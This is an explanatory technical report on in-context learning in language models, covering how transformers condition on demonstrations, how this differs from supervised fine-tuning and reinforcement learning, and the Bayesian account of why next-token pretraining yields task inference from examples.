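# In-context learning as conditioning on demonstrations, compared with supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

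## What does it mean to learn from examples in a prompt?

In-context learning (ICL) is the ability of a pretrained language model to perform a task after reading a few examples of it in its input, without any change to the numbers that make up the model. For example, if someone types three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word on its own, a capable model will usually supply the French. A team at OpenAI named the behaviour in 2020. Researchers still disagree about how it works and whether "learning" is the right word for it.

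### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often somewhat shorter than a word. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. In *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention*, Krishnamurthy (2026) gives the typical vocabulary size as 50,000 to 100,000 entries. Given a sequence of tokens, the model outputs the probability that each entry in the vocabulary comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the sequence and applies the model again.

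Next-token predictions are enough to define a probability for a whole text. Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, write it as a product:

$$\hat P_\theta(x) = \prod_{t} \hat P_\theta\big(x[t] \mid x[1:t-1]\big)$$

Here $x[t]$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ stands for the parameters, or weights, which are all the numbers in the network that training sets. Pretraining is the first stage of training, on 1 to 20 trillion tokens of text by Krishnamurthy's figures. At each position, the training program computes a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. It then adjusts every parameter slightly to lower the loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla \text{loss}(\theta)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. In Phuong and Hutter's pseudocode, the training procedure takes in parameters and returns altered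 ones, while the prompting procedure takes in the trained parameters and a prompt and returns only text.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar layers. The first layer receives one vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and each layer updates these vectors in two steps.

The first step, attention, mixes information across positions. From the vector at each position the layer computes a query vector $q$, a key vector $k$ and a value vector $v$, using matrices that belong to $\theta$. To update one position, it compares the query vector there with the keys of the positions in its context, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values:

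$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde v = \sum_t \alpha_t v_t$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the exponential formula on the left is the softmax. In models that predict the next token, a mask restricts each position to itself and the positions before it. The second step is a feed-forward network, or multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights for all positions. Because the MLP processes each position separately, only attention can move information from an earlier example to the position where the model predicts the answer. After the last layer, one more matrix and a softmax turn the final vector into probabilities over the vocabulary.

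The context window is the largest number of tokens on which the model can base a prediction, so it limits how many examples a prompt can hold. Krishnamurthy puts it at around 100,000 tokens for typical models. The first model in which ICL drew wide attention had a window of 2,048 tokens.

### A prompt with examples in it

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, use this prompt:

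```
Albert Einstein was German
Mahatma Gandhi was Indian
Marie Curie was
```

OpenAI's GPT-3 gave the highest probability to "Polish". Each of the first two lines is a demonstration, one labelled example that consists of an input and its output. The unfinished last line is the query, the new input for which the model must supply the output. (The query vector inside an attention layer is a different thing that happens to share the name.)

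The prompt doesn't name the task. On its own, "Marie Curie was" could continue with "born", "a" or "the", but the two demonstrations shift probability towards a nationality. Xie and colleagues point out that the prompt is odd as a piece of text, because a biography goes from a name to a nationality to an occupation and hardly ever jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Nobody had explicitly trained GPT-3 to learn from lists of examples, either. In a well-known Bayesian explanation, text prediction still produces this ability because the model infers an unobserved task that the examples share.

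With $n$ demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$ and a query $x$, the object of study is the distribution

$$p(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_n, y_n, x;\ \theta_0)$$

The symbol $\theta_0$ stands for the model's parameters after training, which do not change when the model processes the prompt. Everything between the bar and the semicolon is text in the context. Conditioning means computing the probability of an output given that text, which a language model does by ordinary next-token prediction. If $y$ is several tokens long, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning instead use examples or rewards to change the parameters.

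Experimenters have to choose how to get an answer from the model's distribution over outputs. Xie and colleagues took the most probable $y$. For multiple-choice questions, the GPT-3 team compared the probabilities of the listed options, in most cases adjusted for length. For free-form answers, they used beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations at once. An accuracy figure for ICL therefore depends on this choice as well as on the distribution.

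As the model processes the prompt, $\theta_0$ stays fixed, but the network computes new activations, the vectors at every layer and position, which include the keys and values. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that to predict one more token, a layer needs only the newest query vector but the keys and values of every token so far. Programs therefore store the earlier keys and values in a KV cache instead of recomputing them, which saves time but uses more memory.

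Because of the causal mask, vectors at the demonstrations' positions cannot depend on anything that comes later, so the keys and values for the Einstein and Gandhi lines are the same whether the query is about Marie Curie or Charles Darwin. The demonstrations can affect the prediction only through these keys and values, so if the model has picked up the task "give the nationality" in any physical sense, the task is stored in them.

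When the user clears the context, the program throws these numbers away. A fresh run on "Marie Curie was" then produces the same probabilities as if the user had never typed the demonstrations. To get the behaviour back, the user has to supply the examples again or reload a saved copy of the keys and values, which has the same effect.

### Where the term comes from

The term "in-context learning" comes from the GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The usual method at the time was to pretrain a model and then fine-tune it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples for each new task. The team wanted to avoid needing this labelled data. OpenAI had already tried specifying tasks through the input text alone with its previous model, GPT-2, but it performed poorly, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown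 and colleagues suspected that the model was too small. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens, and called the largest GPT-3.

They tested the models in three settings, all without any change of weights. In the zero-shot setting the model receives an instruction in plain language and no demonstration. One-shot adds a single demonstration. Few-shot allows as many as fit in the window, typically 10 to 100. Two of the results for GPT-3, in per cent correct, show what demonstrations could add:

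| Test | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Best earlier result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 68.0 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 | 68.0 |

The earlier TriviaQA record belonged to a fine-tuned system that could also search 21 million documents, so a model with no task-specific training had beaten it from memory. Those scores are now dated, but the LAMBADA results are still instructive. The right answer in LAMBADA is always the last word of a sentence. A plain language model has no way to take that into account, so it also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. Brown and colleagues formatted the demonstrations as sentences with a blank and a one-word answer, which raised the largest model's accuracy by ten points over zero-shot. A single demonstration in that format did worse than none, and the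 format lowered the smallest model's accuracy by almost 20 points. Part of LAMBADA had leaked into the training data, but this seems not to explain the gain, since the score on the uncontaminated part was within half a point of the full score.

The gap between zero-shot and few-shot results often widened as the models grew, which Brown and colleagues took as a sign that larger models make better use of their context. But on some tasks that involve comparing two sentences, such as deciding whether one implies the other, GPT-3 stayed close to chance even with demonstrations.

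They described this as meta-learning, an older idea that means training a system to learn. A slow outer loop runs over many tasks and changes the weights, while a quick inner loop adapts to one task. They called the inner loop "in-context learning" when it takes place within a forward pass, a single run of the network over its input. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) traces the link to work from 2016 on networks whose inner loop ran entirely in their memory or activations. Much of that earlier research deliberately built the training data out of small learning problems, whereas GPT-3's outer loop was just next-token prediction on web pages, books and Wikipedia.

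### How much the term covers, and whether it is learning

Brown and colleagues applied their term to a prompt with an instruction, demonstrations, or both. Lampinen and colleagues define it much more broadly, as any sequence task in which earlier context lowers the loss on later predictions, provided that the best predictor with access to the context beats the best predictor without it. Under this definition, a model learns in context when it follows an instruction, translates better because the prompt introduces a masterful French translator, continues a series of numbers, or works out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy that does not fit in a suitcase.

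In the narrow sense, learning from examples means that the prompt gives labelled pairs of input and output followed by a query, as Mao, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe in *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning*. The formula above describes this case, and this report uses the term in this sense from here on. Most of the theory also concerns this case, because a set of input-output pairs has a clear right answer and a measurable error. Theorists sometimes narrow the term further, to a model trained from scratch only on sequences of such pairs. *TabPFN* (2025), a paper on a transformer trained on large numbers of synthetic datasets, considers the definition in Brown and colleagues too broad for such systems and a well-known statistical definition by Garg and colleagues too narrow. The drawback of the narrow sense is that a result about labelled pairs may not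 apply to instructions or role-play. Lampinen and colleagues warn that the mechanisms behind different kinds of in-context learning could interact or interfere with one another.

One objection to the word "learning" is that the model keeps nothing from the examples afterward. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of that field, puts the word in quotation marks because the weights don't change. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, makes the point more carefully. A conventional learner encodes its observations, usually by updating weights, whereas a language model combines the prompt with frozen weights as it responds. But de Wynter also notes that probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a standard mathematical definition due to Leslie Valiant, doesn't depend on where a learner stores what it has learned. It requires a bound on the error on new inputs that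 holds with high probability. de Wynter's version requires this even when the new inputs come from a different distribution than the examples. A model with fixed weights can in principle meet this definition, so whether one does has to be tested by experiment.

de Wynter ran four models on nine tasks, such as deciding whether a string of binary digits has an even number of zeros, and collected 1.89 million predictions per model. Average accuracy was highest at 50 to 100 demonstrations, far more than "a few examples" suggests. It dropped as the test inputs moved away from the distribution of the demonstrations, and in half of the tasks older methods such as decision trees did better than the models' average. de Wynter concludes that ICL is a form of learning but not a robust one. The models included GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, which are old by now, and the design left out models with built-in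 step-by-step reasoning, so the numbers are weak evidence about current systems. The definitional point does not depend on them.

The other objection is that the model may already have had the skill. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, use a PAC analysis to conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, found that models can learn truly novel tasks from labels in the prompt but have trouble overriding preferences acquired in pretraining. Brown and colleagues had deliberately left this question open and expected the answer to vary with the task. They thought a model might well learn to unscramble words, or to use an invented word in a sentence, from the prompt alone, but must have learned translation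 in pretraining, since a few dozen sentence pairs are too few to teach it French.

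## How do conditioning, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning differ?

Conditioning, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL) all start from a model with trained parameters $\theta_0$ and some data about a task. Each produces a new predictor, which takes a query and assigns probabilities to the possible answers.

### Three maps from data to a predictor

With $D$ as shorthand for the demonstrations, the predictor that conditioning gives for a query $x$ is

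$$p(y \mid D, x;\ \theta_0)$$

SFT can use the same input-output pairs as training targets. For an input $x$ with target output $y^*$, the training program takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y^* \mid x;\ \theta)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the pretraining update to the target tokens of chosen data. After many steps the parameters reach a new value $\theta_D$. The user then asks the query without the examples, so the predictor is $p(y \mid x; \theta_D)$. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) compares SFT to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. In the paper's experiments on artificial languages, both methods used the same strings, SFT as training data and in-context learning as the start of the prompt.

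RL needs no target output. The model samples an answer $y$ from its own distribution, a reward function scores it with a number $r(y)$, and the program takes the step

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\, r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\ \theta), \qquad y \sim p(\cdot \mid x;\ \theta)$$

This is REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. In RL, a "policy" is the distribution from which a system picks its actions. The reward may come from a model of human preferences or from a program that checks whether a mathematical answer is right.

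The goal in RL is to raise the expected reward, $\sum_y p(y \mid x;\theta)\, r(y)$. Because $\nabla p = p\, \nabla \log p$, its gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \sum_y p(y \mid x;\theta)\, r(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\big[r(y)\, \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big]$$

The random step above therefore points, on average, in the direction that increases the expected reward. Computing it requires differentiating the model's log-probability but not the reward, so the reward can be just a yes or no.

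To teach the nationality task by SFT, a trainer would train the model on "Albert Einstein was" with the target "German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was" with the target "Indian", then ask about Marie Curie in a new prompt. With RL, the trainer would let the model finish the Einstein sentence and reward it only if it wrote "German".

### One question with three possible answers

Suppose that after "Marie Curie was" the model allows only three continuations: "born" with probability 0.7, "a" with 0.2 and "Polish" with 0.1. The trainer wants "Polish". The model computes these probabilities by applying a softmax to three scores, called logits. Write $z_a$ for the logit of answer $a$, and $c$ for the correct answer. Then

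$$\frac{\partial \log p_c}{\partial z_a} = \mathbf{1}[a = c] - p_a$$

where $\mathbf{1}[a=c]$ equals 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. The SFT gradient on the logits is therefore

$$(0 - 0.7,\ \ 0 - 0.2,\ \ 1 - 0.1) = (-0.7,\ -0.2,\ 0.9)$$

In RL, let the reward be 1 for "Polish" and 0 for anything else. Nine samples in ten earn nothing, and the parameters don't move. On the tenth, the model happens to write "Polish" and the program takes exactly the SFT step. The average is

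$$0.1 \times (-0.7,\ -0.2,\ 0.9) = (-0.07,\ -0.02,\ 0.09)$$

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give the expected gradient on the logit of any answer $a$ as $p_a (r_a - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the mean reward. Here the mean reward is 0.1, so the expected gradient for "Polish" is $0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.09$.

The expected RL gradient has the same direction as the SFT gradient, but its length is multiplied by the model's probability of success. With a step of size 1 on the logits, SFT raises the probability of "Polish" from 0.10 to 0.32, while the expected RL step raises it to 0.11. In a real network the step changes $\theta$, which moves the logits indirectly, but the RL gradient is still scaled by the same factor.

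The factor also appears when many outputs are correct, as with a mathematical problem that has several valid solutions. Tajwar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* that if $p$ is the total probability of a correct answer, RL follows $\nabla p$ and maximum likelihood follows $\nabla \log p = \nabla p / p$. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) derive a similar identity in *On the Generalization of SFT* by rewriting SFT as a policy gradient. The reward is 1 for an exact match with the reference text, and the gradient has an extra weight of one over the probability of that text.

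They also consider this extra weight a defect because it becomes enormous when the reference text is improbable, which they think makes training unstable and leads the model to overfit. To cancel it, they multiplied the loss on each token by the token's probability. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model, averaged 15.9% on five mathematics tests before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after the modified version. Tajwar and colleagues made the opposite change, adding the inverse-probability weight to RL, and their models matched or beat models trained with a standard RL method on four mathematics tests.

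These results need not conflict, because the two probabilities measure different things. A token in a reference solution may have a low probability only because it is an unusual choice of words, and training the model to copy it teaches little. A low probability of reaching *any* correct answer means the problem is hard for the model, which is a good reason to give that problem more weight.

SFT and RL can also lead to different output distributions. Marie Curie later became a French citizen, so suppose 60% of the training labels for her nationality are "Polish" and 40% are "French". Given enough capacity and training, SFT brings the model towards those proportions. If RL gives a reward of 1 for "Polish" and 0.9 for "French", the policy with the highest expected reward always outputs "Polish". Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*,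 call this distribution collapse. Avoiding it is one reason to use KL-regularised RL, which adds a penalty for moving away from the original model.

### Why reinforcement learning is slow on rare answers

The expected RL gradient is a tenth of the SFT gradient at a success rate of one in ten, and a millionth at one in a million. Common RL methods partly offset this. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers use to train reasoning models, divides rewards by their standard deviation across a group of samples. Tajwar and colleagues calculate that this multiplies the gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the success rate. At a success rate of one in ten, this factor is about 3.3, compared with 10 for maximum likelihood.

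Tajwar and colleagues compared supervised learning with reinforcement learning on a task where both apply, classifying images from the ImageNet collection. One network trained on the correct labels. Another guessed a class and received a reward of 1 if the guess was right. The supervised network improved steadily, while the one trained on rewards made no meaningful progress from its low initial success rate, even with a very large number of guesses per image.

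Unlucky sampling is only part of the problem, since Mei and colleagues found slow progress even with the exact expected gradient. They considered three answers with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The method converged quickly on the best answer from starting probabilities of 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, but progress was slow from 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94. In the second case, the gradient on the best answer's logit starts at about 0.009, compared with 0.038 for the second-best. As the second-best answer becomes more probable, the mean reward rises towards 0.9 and the best answer's advantage over the mean shrinks towards 0.1.

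Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a more general bound. For a single input,

$$\|\nabla_\theta V\| \le 6\, L\, \gamma\, \sigma^{2/3}$$

where $V$ is the expected reward, $L$ the length of the output in tokens and $\gamma$ a measure of how strongly the logits respond to the parameters. The important quantity is $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own outputs. If nearly everything the model writes earns the same mediocre reward, $\sigma$ is close to zero and so is the gradient, however much better some unlikely answer would be. SFT has no such limit, because someone else supplies the better answer. Three of the seven datasets that Razin and colleagues examined contained many inputs of this kind. A short round of SFT before RL helped a great deal. On some datasets, SFT on 1% of the inputs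 let RL reach 96% of the reward it achieved after SFT on all of them. The models were small and old (GPT-2 and T5-base), but the bound doesn't depend on size.

The number of samples RL needs depends on how well the model performs before RL begins. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a simplified language model in which only the last layer learns. If the original model gives the correct response with probability $\alpha$, the number of reward checks grows in proportion to $1/\alpha$. If the original model does no better than chance, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the response. With ten options per token and twenty tokens, a random guess has a one in $10^{20}$ chance of being correct. Giving a reward after every token, rather than only at the end, removes the exponential growth.

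Yet RL often works quickly in practice. A speculative blog post, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), notes that as few as ten training steps can bring strong gains, though a yes-or-no reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt. It proposes that this bit concerns success at the task, whereas most of what SFT teaches concerns incidental choices of wording. However, under the REINFORCE formula, rewarding an answer makes all its tokens more probable, including the incidental ones, just as SFT on that answer would. The effects on incidental choices cancel only on average over many samples. The post accepts that RL needs a model that already succeeds some of the time.

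### Conditioning computes no gradient

Conditioning has no loss, step size or parameter update. The demonstrations about Einstein and Gandhi might change the three probabilities from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), or barely change them. No formula like those above gives the new probabilities, because they depend entirely on what the fixed network computes from the longer input. A wrong label in a demonstration may not make that label more probable for a similar query, whereas a small enough SFT step on a wrong label always raises that label's probability for the input it was paired with, unless the gradient is zero.

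The three-answer example also favours SFT in one respect, since the trainer supplied the answer to the very question asked. Demonstrations give the answers to *other* questions. For a fair comparison, SFT would have to train on Einstein and be tested on Curie. A small step on a pair $(x_i, y_i)$ then changes the query's answer by approximately

$$\Delta \log p(y \mid x) \approx \eta\ \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta)$$

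Training on the question about Einstein affects the answer about Curie to the extent that the two questions' gradients point the same way, which depends on the parameters they share. In conditioning, the Einstein example influences the answer about Curie through attention instead. These two mechanisms need not generalise in the same way, and researchers have measured differences between them.

### Practical differences

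| | Conditioning | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Examples in the prompt | A target for every output token | Usually one reward per output |
| Who writes the outputs | People or another model | People or another model | The model in training |
| How long it lasts | Until the program clears the context | Until further training changes it | Until further training changes it |
| How to undo it | Delete the examples | Reload the old weights | Reload the old weights |
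| Limit on data | The context window | No fixed limit | No fixed limit, but some attempts must succeed |
| Order of examples | Matters | Matters, unless each step averages over all examples | Matters, because each update changes later samples |
| Where the cost falls | On every query | On training | On training, above all on sampling |

The difference in who writes the outputs matters most for long answers. SFT trains the model on someone else's text, so the model rarely sees the situations that its own mistakes create. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a post by an AI company, compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, who plays from positions a novice rarely reaches. RL is like playing alone and being told only who won. The post describes a method that combines elements of both. The model writes its own answers, and a stronger model grades every token.

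It also cites figures from the developers of the Qwen3 models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, 17,920 GPU hours of RL raised a model's score from 55.0% to 67.6%. Grading each token instead raised the score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. The model wrote its own answers in both cases, so the sparse reward seems to account for much of the extra compute RL used. However, grading each token requires a stronger model as the grader.

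An SFT or RL run is easy to undo if the old weights were saved, but reloading them discards everything the model learned in that run. Training can also damage skills it was not meant to change. Thinking Machines report, for example, that training an assistant on new documents degrades its earlier behaviour. A prompt full of examples can also make a model perform worse, but only while the examples are in the context.

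More examples in a prompt don't necessarily help, even when the context window has room for them. Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, tested Google's Gemma-2 models on 23 difficult tasks. When they raised the number of examples per task from 30 to about 150, the largest model's average accuracy with fine-tuning rose from 62.6% to 72.6%. With prompting, its accuracy stayed at about 64%, even though they chose the best number of demonstrations for each task. Combining the methods worked better than using either alone. A model fine-tuned on prompts that contained demonstrations, and given demonstrations again at test time, reached 81.8%. In the notation above, its predictor is $p(y \mid D, x; \theta_D)$.

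Which method takes the least compute depends on how often people will use the result. SFT processes its examples only during training, and afterwards each prompt contains only the query. With conditioning, the program can store the demonstrations' keys and values, but every new token still has to attend to them. This takes far less compute than a training run for a task that comes up a few times, but it may not over millions of queries. RL must also generate its training data, one token at a time, while SFT can process all the tokens of a given text in parallel.

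### Three meanings of "equivalent to gradient descent"

Although conditioning computes no gradient explicitly, several researchers have argued that in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent, the procedure behind SFT. This can mean quite different things, depending in part on which parameters gradient descent is supposed to update. They could be the transformer's own weights, or those of a much smaller model, such as a linear regression, that exists only in the transformer's activations.

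**The same outputs for every query.** Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, define equivalence this way. A training procedure that turns $\theta_0$ into $\theta_D$ is equivalent to in-context learning if

$$p(\cdot \mid D, x;\ \theta_0) = p(\cdot \mid x;\ \theta_D) \quad \text{for all } D \text{ and } x \text{ from the task}$$

"Algorithmic equivalence" compares only the outputs of two procedures, but it is still a strict condition. If two procedures are equivalent, reordering the examples must have the same effect on both. Gradient descent that averages the loss over all examples is unaffected by their order. A model whose predictions change with the order of its demonstrations therefore can't be equivalent to it, though the model could still be equivalent to gradient descent that updates on one example at a time.

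Conditioning on demonstrations is strictly equivalent to changing the weights only if one new set of weights gives the same result for every query. To be equivalent to gradient descent in particular, those weights must also be the ones that gradient steps on the demonstrations would reach. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, showed that running a transformer block with a context gives the same result as running it without the context after a low-rank change to the weights of its MLP. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result, again with a rank-one update, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. But such an update is easy to find for any single query, because a rank-one change is enough to make a matrix send one given nonzero vector to any desired output.

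A stronger claim is that the network's layers carry out the steps of gradient descent, with intermediate results that correspond to successive updates. Matching outputs can't establish this. In linear regression, gradient descent and Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, can reach the same solution through different steps. *Transformers as Cross-Task Learners* (2026) cites evidence that trained linear transformers can implement a form of gradient descent, along with other experiments that favour Newton-type methods. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) notes that independently trained networks can also behave alike but differ internally.

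Two methods that give the same answers on familiar inputs can give different answers on unfamiliar ones. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) discusses transformers trained to do least-squares regression from examples in the prompt. Their answers matched those of least squares on the usual prompts, but they failed on prompts from a different distribution. A network that carried out least squares should not fail there, so the earlier match had not shown that the transformers used that method.

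The weakest claim is that, for a given task, there are weights with which a transformer's forward pass reproduces gradient descent. Researchers can construct these weights by hand in a proof, or find them by training a network on only that task. Shen and colleagues contrast this with the claim that the equivalence holds for *any* weights that ordinary pretraining produces, on any well-defined task. An existence proof shows that a transformer can reproduce gradient descent, but it gives no reason to think that training on web text produces those weights, and it doesn't rule out other weights that solve the same task by a different method.

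## Why would predicting text teach a model to infer a task from examples?

The pretraining loss measures only how well a model predicts the next token and has no term for tasks or demonstrations. But texts such as lists of biographies, phrase books and pages of football results each follow their own pattern throughout, and a model that picks up the pattern from the first few lines can predict the later lines better. A short derivation makes this exact for the best possible predictor.

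### The predictor with the lowest loss

Suppose that every training sequence arises in two steps. A random process first picks a latent task $\tau$, the unobserved rule or topic that the whole sequence shares, from a prior distribution $p(\tau)$. It then generates the sequence $s$ from $p(s \mid \tau)$. The training program receives $s$ but never $\tau$. If a model gives the sequence the probability $q(s)$, its expected log loss is

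$$L(q) = \sum_\tau p(\tau) \sum_s p(s \mid \tau)\,\big[-\log q(s)\big] = -\sum_s p(s) \log q(s), \qquad p(s) = \sum_\tau p(\tau)\, p(s \mid \tau)$$

The task drops out because $\log q(s)$ does not depend on it. What remains compares the model with $p(s)$, a mixture of all the tasks weighted by their prior probabilities. The loss then splits into two parts:

$$L(q) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_s p(s) \log \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}$$

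The first part is the entropy of the mixture, which does not depend on the model. The second is the KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is never negative and equals zero only when $q = p$. The mixture is therefore the Bayes-optimal predictor, the one with the lowest expected loss under the stated prior.

A mixture sounds like a fixed average, which would be no use for adapting to a prompt. But a language model outputs *conditional* probabilities. For demonstrations $D$, a query $x$ and an answer $y$, dividing $p(D, x, y)$ by $p(D, x)$ gives

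$$p(y \mid D, x) = \sum_\tau p(\tau \mid D, x)\; p(y \mid D, x, \tau), \qquad p(\tau \mid D, x) \propto p(\tau)\, p(D, x \mid \tau)$$

This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the correct predictions for each task, weighted by the task's probability given the context. The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. A model that reached the minimum of the pretraining loss would therefore make the same predictions as Bayesian inference over tasks, even though nobody had labelled the tasks or programmed the rule.

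*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) made this argument for neural networks with memory before GPT-3 existed. The argument also applies to squared loss, not only log loss. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2025) explains that the best prediction under squared loss is the posterior mean, which is the average of the tasks' predicted values, weighted by how probable each task is given the examples.

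### Two tasks and three demonstrations

A simple example has two tasks. Under task A, which has a prior probability of 0.1, each line gives a person's nationality. Under task B, which has a prior probability of 0.9, the text is ordinary biographical prose. A demonstration such as "Albert Einstein was German" has probability 0.5 under A and 0.1 under B. (Real probabilities would be far lower, but only the ratio between the tasks matters.) The query "Marie Curie was" is equally probable under both tasks, and the answer "Polish" has probability 0.9 under A and 0.05 under B.

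After one demonstration, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(A \mid D) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.5}{0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 0.36$$

The probability of "Polish" is then $0.36 \times 0.9 + 0.64 \times 0.05 = 0.35$. Further demonstrations continue the trend:

| Demonstrations | Odds of A to B | Posterior probability of A | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 | 0.135 |
| 1 | 5 : 9 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
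| 2 | 25 : 9 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 125 : 9 | 0.93 | 0.84 |

Each demonstration multiplies the odds of A by five, because it is five times as probable under A. The order of the demonstrations makes no difference here. The probability of "Polish" can approach 0.9 but not exceed it, while a predictor that ignored the demonstrations would stay at 0.135. If the text continues with "Polish" after three demonstrations, that predictor's loss is 2.0, compared with 0.17 for the Bayesian one. The Bayesian predictor can do worse on an individual text, such as prose that happens to open with three such lines, but no predictor does better on average.

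Rare tasks are surprisingly cheap to identify. The mixture $p(s)$ is at least $p(\tau^*)\, p(s \mid \tau^*)$, where $\tau^*$ is the true task, so

$$-\log p(s) \;\le\; -\log p(s \mid \tau^*) + \log \frac{1}{p(\tau^*)}$$

The Bayesian predictor's total log loss exceeds that of a predictor that knew the task from the start by at most $\log(1/p(\tau^*))$, however long the sequence. Ortega and colleagues use this bound to show that the average extra loss per symbol falls to zero. The limit is 2.3 nats (the unit of log loss with natural logarithms) for task A and 13.8 for a task with a prior of one in a million. If each demonstration still multiplied the odds by five, nine demonstrations would make even that rare task more likely than not. Reinforcement learning is very slow when successes are that rare, though the comparison is loose because a task's prior and a model's success rate are different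 quantities. The bound also applies to an ideal predictor, and a real network may never have learned a task that was so rare in its training data.

### Learning to infer once, then reusing it

The posterior can be computed by hand for two tasks, but computing it for each new prompt is usually impractical when there are billions of possible tasks. Ortega and colleagues point out that training avoids this problem. The training program samples a task, samples a sequence from it and adjusts the network to lower the log loss on that sequence. If the network can represent the optimal predictor and training finds it, the trained network maps any context directly to the optimal prediction, with no change to its weights. This is called amortised inference, because the inference rule is worked out during training and reused for every later prediction. The network does not have to carry out Bayes' rule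 step by step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes the forward pass as approximating the input-output map that Bayes' rule would define.

The team tested this by training a small LSTM, a type of network that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory state forward, on sequences of ten coin tosses. Each sequence came from a coin with its own unknown bias. If every bias is equally likely in advance, the best estimate of the probability of heads after $h$ heads in $n$ tosses is $(h+1)/(n+2)$. Only the counts of heads and tails matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should lead to the same memory state. When the team plotted the trained network's memory states, they formed almost the grid that the theory predicts, with one point for each pair of counts.

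Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, use amortisation to compare ways of adapting a model. One function turns a task's data into a task-specific representation, and another uses that representation to answer queries. In ordinary training, the first function is gradient descent, the representation is a set of weights, and nothing carries over from one task to the next. Model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML) carries over a good starting point for the weights, and a learned optimiser carries over the update rule. For in-context learning, the representation is the examples themselves. Everything the system has learned about how to learn is stored in the function that reads them, which for a language model means the pretrained weights.

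Some developers now use the method deliberately. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, introduced prior-data fitted networks, which are transformers trained on nothing but artificial datasets. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample a dataset from a chosen prior over tasks.
2. Hide the labels of some of its points.
3. Give the network the remaining labelled points $D$ and a hidden point's input $x$.
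4. Take a gradient step to lower $-\log q_\theta(y \mid x, D)$, where $y$ is the hidden label.

By the derivation above, the loss equals the expected KL divergence from the posterior predictive distribution to the network's output, plus a constant. The method needs only a program that generates data from the prior. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard alternative that draws samples from the posterior, needs both a formula for the posterior up to a constant factor and a long computation for every new dataset.

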